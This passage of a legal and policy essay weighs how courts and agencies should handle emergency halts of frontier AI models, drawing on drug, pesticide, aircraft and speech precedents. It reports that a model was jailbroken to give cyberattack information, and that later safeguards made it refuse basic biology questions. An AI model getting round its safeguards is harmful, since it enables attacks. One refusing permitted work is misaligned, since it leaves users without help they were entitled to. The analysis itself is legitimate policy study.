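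The deadline may not be the whole cause. A drug with a questionable safety record takes longer to review, so its review is more likely to be unfinished as the deadline approaches. The comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, many of which must have been difficult to review too, and this partly corrects for the problem.

The finding applies only partly to judges. It covers only drugs the FDA approved, so it cannot show how many good drugs hurried reviewers turned down. A hurried judge might make the opposite mistake and extend a halt to be safe. An interim ruling is also easier to correct than a drug approval, because the case continues and either side can return with new tests. But FDA reviewers are specialists with months to work, while a judge may be new to the science and have only days.

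In the TikTok case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that, with only a handful of days after the hearing, he could not be as certain as he would like. He still voted to uphold the law. If nine justices and their clerks felt rushed by a mainly legal question, a single trial judge would probably find it much harder to rule by a deadline on a model's ability to make weapons. It would be safer to set a short deadline for deciding whether the halt continues and a longer one for deciding whether the model is dangerous.

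### What is hard about an AI case

Some of the government's evidence may be secret. In the TikTok case, government lawyers gave the court classified material that TikTok could not see. TikTok's *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) objected to this and claimed the government had admitted it had no evidence that China had ever manipulated what Americans saw on the app or misused their data. TikTok had asked the judges to exclude the material or appoint a special master, an outside lawyer or expert who could examine it for the court. Lawfare reports that the judges refused and decided the case on the public filings alone.

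This was fair in the TikTok case because the public filings were enough to decide it. It would work badly if the main evidence against a model were a classified test of its hacking ability. A judge who ignored the test might release a dangerous model. If she read it in private, the developer's engineers could not point out any result the testers had misread. Letting a few of the developer's lawyers and engineers see the test would be better, but they need security clearances, which can take months, so the government would have to clear them before any dispute began.

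Experts may also disagree in good faith about what a model can do. Its test score depends on how long the testers work, which tools they give it, how many attempts they allow and whether its safeguards are switched on. A model may fail only because the testers did not try hard enough. The judge then has to decide which test comes closest to what a real attacker would do, because the scores don't show that.

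The Anthropic injunction is weak evidence that judges can resolve such disputes quickly. The technical question was whether Anthropic could alter or disable a model after the military had installed it. An Anthropic executive swore that it could not, comparing the model to a cake that the chef cannot change once it is on the diner's table. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the judge understood the issues well, "as they did not require a technical background". Judges would need that background to rule on a dispute about biological weapons.

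The model may also change during the case. Zen sold much the same magnets for years, but a developer can retrain a model or add safeguards in a week. A judge who considers only the version the agency tested may rule on a model nobody uses, but if she lets in each new version, the agency has to keep repeating its tests. At the median pace of one new leader every 6.9 months, about four models would have led Epoch AI's index before the case ended. A court could limit the problem by ordering the developer to preserve the disputed version and having the same tests run on that version and its replacement.

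### Who gains from delay

The Denka case shows how a company behaves when its product stays in use until the court rules. Denka asked for more time, demanded evidence, sued back and proposed a pause. Its law firm, Bracewell (2025), lists fending off the injunction request among its achievements for the client. Some of this was surely legitimate, since a company accused of causing cancer should be able to examine the science. But production continued in the meantime, and the judge could not easily tell whether Denka cared more about examining the science or about continuing to produce.

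Under a default-to-suspension rule, the agency has the same opportunity to delay. It can ask for another round of tests, be slow to declassify a report, or replace an order with a slightly different one so the developer has to restart its lawsuit. This can happen without bad faith, because a busy agency will naturally assign its lawyers to cases it might lose by waiting rather than to one where the halt continues anyway.

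If the halt will lapse on a set day, the developer gains by stalling. Under the TikTok law, by contrast, the company needed a quick ruling because its app could stay on the market only until January 19.

Lawmakers could discourage both sides from asking for time they don't need by making a delay count against the side that requests it. Suppose a halt lapses on day 45. If the developer wants 20 more days to prepare its experts, the halt could last until day 65. If the agency wants the extra 20 days, the full halt could become a partial restriction after day 45 until the judge rules.

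### What could speed courts up

Giving these cases priority on the docket is the easiest remedy to write into a bill, but it may achieve little. A federal statute already requires judges to expedite requests for preliminary injunctions, yet the request against Denka was pending for almost two years.

Agreed schedules have a better record. Both sides kept to theirs in the TikTok case, according to the ABA Journal. In the Zen case, the 120-day agreement gave the district judge time to decide the whole dispute instead of a preliminary injunction, and he ruled 20 days after the parties extended it. But the side that benefits from delay has no reason to agree to a schedule. A bill could set a standard timetable that applies unless both sides choose another.

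Technical advisers would help judges with contested tests. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts, but finding suitable people and giving them time to study the evidence takes a long time. In 1996 a judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants set up a panel of four scientists, who reported about two years later. For AI, a court would need a list of experts who already had clearances and had disclosed any ties to developers. The drug-review study similarly recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times.

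A specialised court could combine these advantages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps in national security cases, consists of ordinary federal judges who serve there part-time and are used to handling secret evidence. But it usually hears only from the government, so its procedures would need substantial changes to let the developer respond. A court for AI halts might also hear only one or two cases a year, too few for its judges to gain much experience. Assigning the cases to three or four judges in Washington, with a list of advisers and staff who have security clearances, would provide most of the benefit without the expense of a new court.

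None of this would have shortened the five years the Zen case spent inside the agency. If the agency must finish its own proceedings before anyone can sue, the law needs to set a deadline for those proceedings too.

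## How officials have used and misused powers to halt products

If a court needs months to rule, the officials who can halt a product decide what happens to it for most of that time. Critics of such powers fear that officials will use them too readily, perhaps against companies they dislike, while others fear that officials will hesitate until people have died. Evidence supports both fears, and one agency has provided examples of each.

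### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available to far fewer customers. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export letter barring access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the letter did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic cut off all users to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

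Officials were worried about a jailbreak. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had used Fable 5 to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic, which said it had received only verbal evidence, gave a much milder account of what it believed to be the same finding. It said someone had asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already public. Both accounts could be accurate, because a person has to find a flaw before repairing or exploiting it.

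Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. The company had expected people to find narrower ones, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop misuse. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a halt, no developer could release a new model.

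Anthropic's best argument is the comparison with GPT-5.5. Its argument about narrow jailbreaks is weaker, because outsiders had got past the safeguards within days of the launch, and officials had some reason to wonder what a hostile intelligence agency might find in a month. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration feared misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. But the letter was poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and the letter covered only foreigners because it relied on export law.

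On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes as selected government organisations and Sobhan describes as a few American cybersecurity firms. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the users more than the safeguards. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

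In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. It also added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users soon complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and handled less of their coding. Counting only the days a model is offline leaves out this kind of harm to users.

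Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The published terms include no end date. Although the order lasted 18 days, it thus gave the department continuing influence over the company's later models, and no outsider had examined the evidence for the order.

### Why no judge reviewed the order

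Anthropic complied that evening and negotiated, and there is no report that it sued over the order. A lawsuit would have faced serious obstacles. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the main export statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from that law's judicial-review provisions. If the letter was issued under the export statute, Anthropic could not have asked a judge to decide whether the order was arbitrary. The department's rules allow an appeal to one of its own senior officials within 45 days, but the order stays in force during the appeal unless that official suspends it.

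Judges can still hear a claim that an export order violates the Constitution or goes entirely beyond the department's powers. Anthropic might have had a respectable argument that the department had exceeded its powers. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the department had treated renting out computing capacity as a service that export rules did not cover, and a customer who sends questions to a hosted model never receives its weights. But the Supreme Court warned in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed. Ignoring the letter to test it in court would have been reckless, because a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

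Even with full access to the courts, Anthropic might have preferred to negotiate. Its injunction against the Pentagon took 17 days. At that pace, a lawsuit filed on June 12 would have produced a ruling on June 29, one day before the department lifted the controls.

A developer also needs officials' goodwill for its next release, so a right to sue over orders does not help it much when officials can get what they want without issuing one. Before June, the White House had refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to an earlier Mythos model, according to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, and Anthropic accepted this although the legal basis was doubtful. The policy analyst Neil Chilson warned at the time that such informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 followed the same pattern.

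### The June order under each design

The table applies the four designs to the June dispute, using the FRONTIER Act for the first, a 14-day limit for the second and a 30-day wait for the fourth.

| Design | Fable 5 on the evening of June 12 | When someone outside the department would have examined the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Halt stands during review | Offline | After a final order, so probably never |
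| Halt lapses unless confirmed | Offline | By June 26 |
| Only a court can halt | Online, unless a judge had already acted | Before any halt |
| Product waits before release | In use, if the reviewers had cleared it | Before June 9, if the reviewers were independent |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which a few minor flaws would hardly support. If the Secretary had made that finding anyway, Anthropic would at least have received written reasons and could have asked for a hearing. The provisional order could still have lasted until July 27, and the Secretary could have withdrawn it on June 30 without a judge ever reviewing the evidence.

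The effect of a time limit on a suspension depends on whether it expires before the parties settle. Under a three-day limit like the one in British food law, government lawyers would have had to go to court over the weekend, before they had put their evidence in writing. The Clean Air Act's 60-day limit would have run until August 11, long after the dispute ended.

If suspension had required a court order, the Commerce Department would have needed a sworn statement, perhaps from the Amazon researchers. A judge convinced by it could have issued a temporary order that night, and might have limited it to the jailbreak technique. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, each day spent preparing the case would have left the model open to attackers.

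A waiting period might have changed the least, because government testers had already worked on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. More time would have helped if Amazon's researchers had taken part, or if the law had required officials to object in writing before June 9. Otherwise the finding would still have come as a surprise shortly after release.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

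Some critics distrusted the June order because the same administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop two contractual limits on military use of its Claude models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without limits. President Trump announced a government-wide ban at 3:47 pm on February 27, before the deadline.

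Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction on March 26. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures under review. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access models the military had already installed, a claim government lawyers later stopped defending.

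The judge also compared what officials said with what they did. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2. Days before the ban, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after the ban, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with the company and told it that the two sides were "very close". Officials who feared sabotage would not normally behave this way.

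Lin's judgment cancelled the designation and the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out the ban, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The Pentagon can still choose another supplier. Lin refused to delay the judgment even briefly, because the government had complied with the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm. The government's appeal against that injunction has been on hold since April. It had until October 26 to appeal against the final judgment, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case in October.

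The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, which sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, three judges refused to suspend that designation. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on the case. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

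| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may "manipulate" a product, even with good motives |
| Why officials acted | Anthropic had criticised them | The contract talks had failed |
| Whether they had to hear Anthropic first | Yes, because nothing was too urgent | No, because the need was urgent |
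| Result | The judge cancelled the designation | The designation stands |

The wording of the two statutes explains the first difference but not the second. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority in Washington noted that the Pentagon had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of public advocacy and had kept negotiating after the company published calls for limits on AI. Lin gave more weight to what officials said and did in the days around the ban. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the two findings as inconsistent.

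Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

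Although these are procurement cases, they suggest how a hostile administration might use a vaguely worded power. Court review helped Anthropic much more where the statute was narrow and the judge tested the government's reasons than where the statute was broad and the judges deferred. A bill that requires a court to confirm each halt would therefore also need to specify how closely the judge must examine the government's reasons.

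### The argument over unchecked power

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no president should have sole control over the release of frontier models. Because the rules for the administration's voluntary review are secret, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a power to restrict models temporarily. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it.

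The administration's defenders say the government cannot depend on a company's goodwill in matters of security. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons on the day the export controls ended. In the Pentagon dispute, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but thought she had underestimated the risk of relying on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. His publisher, the America First Policy Institute, is close to Trump. The court majority in Washington did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

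The way the June order ended also counts somewhat in the government's favour. Officials lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with the Amazon finding. If they had mainly wanted to hurt the company, they could have kept its best models offline much longer, because no deadline or judge would have stopped them. But one reasonable result does not show that the procedure is safe. The next Secretary could use the same power for a worse reason, and the affected company would have no better way to find out why.

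### When officials waited

The EPA can suspend a pesticide before holding a hearing if it finds an emergency, but it has done so only a few times since the 1970s. In 1979 it stopped most uses of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T after a study linked spraying around Alsea, Oregon, to miscarriages. Other scientists found serious flaws in the study. When the manufacturer, Dow, sued, the judge wrote that he would not have ordered the suspension on that evidence, but he left it in force because the EPA's decision was not clearly unreasonable. The herbicide contained traces of dioxin, which scientists now consider a human carcinogen, so the EPA may have been right to suspend it despite the study's flaws.

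In October 1986 EPA suspended another weedkiller, dinoseb, because it could cause birth defects in the children of exposed farm workers. Growers in the Pacific Northwest, who had few substitutes for some crops, went to court. A federal judge found that EPA had not properly considered their losses and let them use dinoseb under conditions the next season. The suspension still protected workers in the rest of the country. A court can therefore correct part of an emergency order, which is useful when a halt is right in general but too costly for one group of users.

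EPA did not use the power again for almost 38 years. In 2013 it told the maker of DCPA, a weedkiller used on broccoli and onions, to provide a study of the chemical's effects on the thyroid, including before birth. The study was due in January 2016, but the company did not submit it until August 2022. In 2023 EPA estimated that pregnant workers could be exposed to 4 to 20 times the level it considered safe for the fetus, and in August 2024 it issued the emergency suspension. An emergency power does little good if the agency cannot make a company hand over test results on time. In this case the company was able to sell DCPA for nearly all of that period, although it held the missing evidence or could have produced it.

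The equivalent power for medicines has been used even less. Since 1962 the cabinet secretary responsible for health has been able to suspend an approved drug immediately as an "imminent hazard". The only known use was in July 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Nine months earlier, the FDA's outside advisers had recommended withdrawing it, and consumer advocates had petitioned for a suspension that April. Officials' estimates of the deaths ranged from dozens to hundreds a year. Even then, the secretary gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments, because stopping a diabetes drug overnight can also kill. Hospitals that depend on an AI model might need a similar transition, if the danger allowed one.

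The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of waiting too long. On October 29, 2018, a flight-control system on a Lion Air jet repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading, and the jet crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but let the planes keep flying. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency judged the risk acceptable for the months Boeing needed to change the software.

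On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the planes on March 11, and the European Union did the same on March 12. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for grounding them, but it did so on March 13, when new satellite data made the similarity between the two flights hard to deny. It kept the planes grounded for 20 months.

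Fear of being blamed for a disaster does not always make officials quick to halt a product. FAA officials could expect severe blame for a second crash, yet they waited to ground the plane. Boeing and its airline customers could have caused an uproar over an unnecessary grounding, whereas a small heater manufacturer can do little to embarrass officials who halt its product by mistake. The larger the company, the more likely officials are to worry more about a mistaken halt than about the danger. Frontier AI developers are among the largest companies in the world, yet officials suspended one developer's best models within three days of release. Those officials did not have to prove an emergency first, as the EPA must, or publish their reasons.

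Experience under the old safety statutes gives little reason to fear that a well-defined emergency power soon becomes routine. But the number of emergency orders can't show whether agencies were right to hold back each time, because an agency that rarely uses its power may face few emergencies or may be missing many of them.

### When officials blamed the wrong product

In May 2011 an outbreak of *E. coli* that would kill more than 50 people filled hospitals in northern Germany. On May 26 Hamburg's health minister named Spanish cucumbers as a source, because tests had found *E. coli* on some of them. Five days later further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain from the one causing the outbreak. On June 10 German officials traced the outbreak to sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony.

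Spanish growers estimated that they were losing €200 million a week. The European Union eventually paid €227 million to vegetable growers across its member states, little more than the Spanish growers' estimate for one week. The Hamburg announcement was a warning, not an order to take cucumbers off sale, so growers had no order to ask a court to suspend. The losses came from how shoppers and foreign governments reacted to the warning.

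American officials had made a similar mistake three years earlier. In June 2008 the FDA warned consumers nationwide not to eat certain raw tomatoes because of a salmonella outbreak. It withdrew the warning on July 17. Investigators later found the outbreak strain on jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico, but never on a tomato. Growers put their losses at more than $100 million. Seaside Farm, a South Carolina grower that claimed to have lost $15 million, sued the government for negligence. The suit failed in 2016 because federal law bars negligence claims over officials' policy judgments.

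When officials blame the wrong product, they act against a safe one and leave the dangerous one on sale. In one case, growers threw away safe tomatoes while people kept eating contaminated peppers. Officials investigating an AI-assisted cyberattack could make the same mistake by suspending the best-known model when the attackers had used another.

Still, it is hard to say that Hamburg's officials should have kept quiet. People were dying, the cucumbers did carry bacteria, and confirming the strain took five days. A warning that described the test as preliminary and gave a date for the next result might have cost growers less while still informing consumers.

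### Making officials careful without making them timid

Most bills rely on written findings to keep officials honest. In the Pentagon case, a memorandum written after the decision mainly showed the judge how little officials had considered beforehand. Findings written at the time of the decision are harder to adjust. In a true emergency, officials might have time for only a single page, with a fuller version a few days later. Written reasons could also help prevent delay. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes did not become public until December 2019, a year after analysts made it. If the law had required the agency to publish the estimate and explain why the planes could keep flying, airlines and foreign regulators could have made their own decisions before the second crash.

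Notice to legislators is a weaker check. Both statutes the Pentagon used require it to notify congressional committees, but that did not prevent the dispute. Legislators can hold hearings and ask for documents, but a committee cannot lift an order. An override would be a stronger check, but Congress would have to pass it as an ordinary law, which a president who supported the halt could veto. Notice is most valuable when the evidence is secret, because members with security clearances may be the only outsiders who see it.

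A ban on repeat orders would have limited the June settlement, which lets the Commerce Department reimpose its restrictions if circumstances change. The FRONTIER Act's ban exempts orders based on materially different facts, and new facts about frontier models emerge all the time. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, and officials could cite each one as a reason for a new order. The ban would work better if new facts had to show a greater danger, not merely another route to the same one. It also needs a clear statute, since officials could otherwise turn to a different power. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means clause tries to prevent this.

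Compensation has the strongest effect on officials, and it can make them too reluctant to act. British food law pays only for mistaken closures, but American pesticide law once required EPA to compensate companies and farmers for stocks of a pesticide that it had suspended and then cancelled, even when it was right about the danger. The payments for a single product could take up a large share of the pesticide programme's budget, and critics argued that they discouraged EPA from acting. In 1988 Congress ended most payments to manufacturers unless it specifically voted the money, and moved farmers' claims to a general government fund.

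At the invented figure of $30 million a day used earlier, an 18-day halt of a safe frontier model would cost $540 million. An agency that had to pay that from its own budget might never halt anything. The FAA would have faced the same problem in November 2018, when nobody had yet proved that the planes were unsafe. Paying from the general treasury would remove most of the fear of halting a product, but also most of the incentive to be careful. A compromise would charge the agency a small fixed share and the treasury the rest. Officials would then notice a mistake without facing ruin, and a report to Congress on each payment would make the mistake public.

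A statute that promised compensation for mistaken halts could also make it harder for developers to win a stay. In April the judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic's financial losses were irreparable because it could not later recover them from the government, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026). If compensation were available, government lawyers could argue that money would repair the damage, as EU judges already tend to assume. A large developer could wait for the payment, but a start-up with one product might win its case and still go out of business before the money arrived. A compensation clause should therefore state that the prospect of payment does not count against a stay.

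## What the US Constitution allows

The Constitution limits which default Congress can choose for an interim halt. Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government may not take anyone's property without due process of law, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. If judges treat a frontier model as a product, like a heater, officials can usually suspend it immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. If judges treat it as speech, which the First Amendment protects, officials will probably have to go to court quickly, and the suspension may have to end if the court is slow. The Supreme Court has not decided which treatment applies, so anyone drafting a bill must plan for both.

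### Products: act first, hear later

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had rotted and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. When the company refused, the city blocked its deliveries. The Supreme Court held that the inspectors did not need a hearing before destroying the poultry, because rotten food is dangerous and the owner could sue them afterwards. To win that lawsuit, the inspectors would have to show that the poultry had rotted.

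The Constitution allows the government to seize a product before a hearing even when the danger is less immediate than food poisoning. In 1948 federal officials seized shipments of Nutrilite, a food supplement, eleven times because they thought its sales booklet misled buyers. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed the seizures without a prior hearing because the distributor could contest them in court afterward. Justice Robert Jackson dissented because the lower court had found that officials used the many seizures to harass the distributor.

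*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gave judges a general test for how much procedure is enough. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the chance of a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing that safeguard. The Court allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing, although people in his position typically waited more than a year for a decision.

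When a suspension comes before the hearing, the hearing may have to follow promptly. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but found the law unconstitutional as applied to him, because it did not assure him a prompt hearing afterward. He could have served the full 15 days before anyone decided whether he was at fault.

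The government had more time in the U.S. Supreme Court case *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). A federal banking agency had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law gave the agency 30 days from his request to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. The justices unanimously held that taking the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. They reasoned that the banker also had an interest in the agency not deciding too hastily, and that the indictment made a baseless suspension unlikely.

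In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state university to suspend a police officer who had been arrested on drug charges, without pay and without first holding a hearing. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the later hearing had come soon enough.

### How an AI order would fare as a product halt

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act compares well with these cases on timing. A developer that asked for a hearing would have a decision within 30 days, while the banker might have waited 90 days. Holding the hearing inside the agency, as in the banker's case, is also normal.

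The evidence required for a provisional order is a weaker point. The trainer's suspension followed a laboratory test, the banker's an indictment and the police officer's an arrest. Section 8 requires no such outside evidence for a provisional order. The poultry inspectors also relied on their own judgment, but the owner could take them to court afterwards. A developer seems to have no such remedy if the provisional order ends without a final one. A judge applying *Mathews* might well find that a 45-day order without outside evidence or any prospect of a court case carries too great a risk of error.

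Congress could fix this with a small change, either by letting developers challenge an expired provisional order or by requiring support from an independent assessor within a week or two. This is less of a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act because an incident must already have occurred and the company can go to court immediately.

Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) expect courts to let the government withdraw a dangerous model's licence before a full hearing, because an uncontrollable model would be far more dangerous than diseased food. That seems right if officials have good evidence of the danger. But officials are no less likely to be mistaken when the feared disaster is larger, and *Mathews* requires judges to consider the risk of error as well as the size of the harm.

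A developer also has a stronger due process claim against a halt than against a waiting period. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not renew a lecturer's one-year contract, and the Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he had only hoped for another year. A developer waiting for its first approval is in a similar position, but one whose model is already on sale would lose something it already has. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to define when a developer's entitlement begins and to make licences expire unless renewed.

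A court-only rule easily satisfies due process because a judge hears the case before any lasting halt. A rule under which the halt lapses after a few weeks also does, if the developer gets a hearing reasonably soon. If models are products, Congress can choose almost any of the defaults, and the main constitutional risk is an order that no outsider reviews.

### Speech: the censor must go to court

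A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before anyone publishes it. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional. The leading case on the procedure for imposing one is the Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who owned a Baltimore theatre, deliberately showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. Middle Tennessee State University's article *Freedman v. Maryland* describes the film as an unobjectionable French drama about the Irish revolution. The state admitted that the board would have approved it, but convicted him anyway.

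Maryland suspended films by default. If the state censorship board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue, and nobody could show the film until the exhibitor won. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. The state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case.

The Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction and set three requirements for film censorship. The censor must, within a short, fixed period, either approve the film or go to court and prove that it is unprotected. Any restraint before the ruling may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that lets a court decide properly. The procedure must also ensure a prompt final court decision.

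One reason was that the censor's job is to censor, so a board may care less about free expression than a judge would. Another was that an exhibitor might earn too little from one film to pay for a long lawsuit. The Court also worried that an exhibitor could win the case after the best time to show the film had passed. That concern applies strongly to AI, where a top model's lead is usually short.

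### How the Court set 14 and 60 days

*Freedman* did not define "brief", but the U.S. Supreme Court set specific time limits for customs seizures in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971). On October 24, 1969, Milton Luros returned from Europe with 37 photographs, some or all of them intended for an illustrated edition of the *Kama Sutra*. Customs officers seized them as obscene, and government lawyers sued 13 days later to keep them.

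The customs law told officials to go to court but set no deadline. The Court read deadlines into the law instead of striking it down, giving officials 14 days to sue and the trial court another 60 to decide. It based these limits on earlier cases, many of which had met them. In others, officials had taken up to six months to sue, and courts up to seven months to finish. Delays that the importer caused would not count. The Court added that other situations might call for different limits.

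The customs and Clean Air Act limits both happen to total 74 days, but the Clean Air Act gives most of that time to the agency, while customs officials must sue by day 14 and the court gets the rest. If the court misses its deadline through no fault of the importer, the government can lose the seizure. A constitutional rule about speech thus produced a rule that releases goods by default.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the Court had written a new statute and noting that the government had met the deadline the Court created "by one day". The majority accepted that there are limits to how far a court can change a statute to save it. A few months earlier, in *Blount v. Rizzi* (1971), the Court had refused to save a postal law against obscene mail because the law gave officials no authority to seek a court's approval, and adding that authority would have meant rewriting the law.

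| Procedure | Who must go to court | Longest wait before that | Deadline for the first ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland film board (1965) | The exhibitor | No limit | None | Unconstitutional |
| Chicago film ordinance (1968) | The city | 50 to 57 days | None | Unconstitutional |
| Customs seizures (1971) | The government | 14 days | 60 days | Constitutional, with the added deadlines |
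| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | The developer | 45 days | None | Not yet law |

Later cases made exceptions to *Freedman*. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about licences for sex shops, three justices wrote that the city did not have to start the lawsuit, because a business that needs a licence to operate has reason enough to sue. A large AI developer has at least as much reason to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a park could require permits for large gatherings without *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the rule applied regardless of what the speakers wanted to say. A halt on an AI model might therefore not need those safeguards if it has nothing to do with what the model says.

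### A hydrogen bomb and an encryption program

Few courts have had to decide whether the government may hold back technical information because of what people could do with it. In March 1979, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had relied on unclassified sources. Warren did not think readers could build a bomb from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He decided that wrongly silencing the magazine would be a less terrible mistake than helping to cause a nuclear war.

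The government dropped *United States v. The Progressive* in September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine had waited more than six months, and no appeals court ruled on whether the halt was lawful. The halt became pointless once someone else published. A halt on releasing one AI model's weights would likewise become pointless if a rival released an equally capable model.

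The courts had moved much faster over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 15 days after a judge first stopped *The New York Times* from publishing. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher argued in 2025 that the government would struggle to meet that standard for AI research, because no clear precedent supports a prior restraint based on speculative dangers, even existential ones. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July gives government lawyers a real incident to cite, although it was far from a catastrophe.

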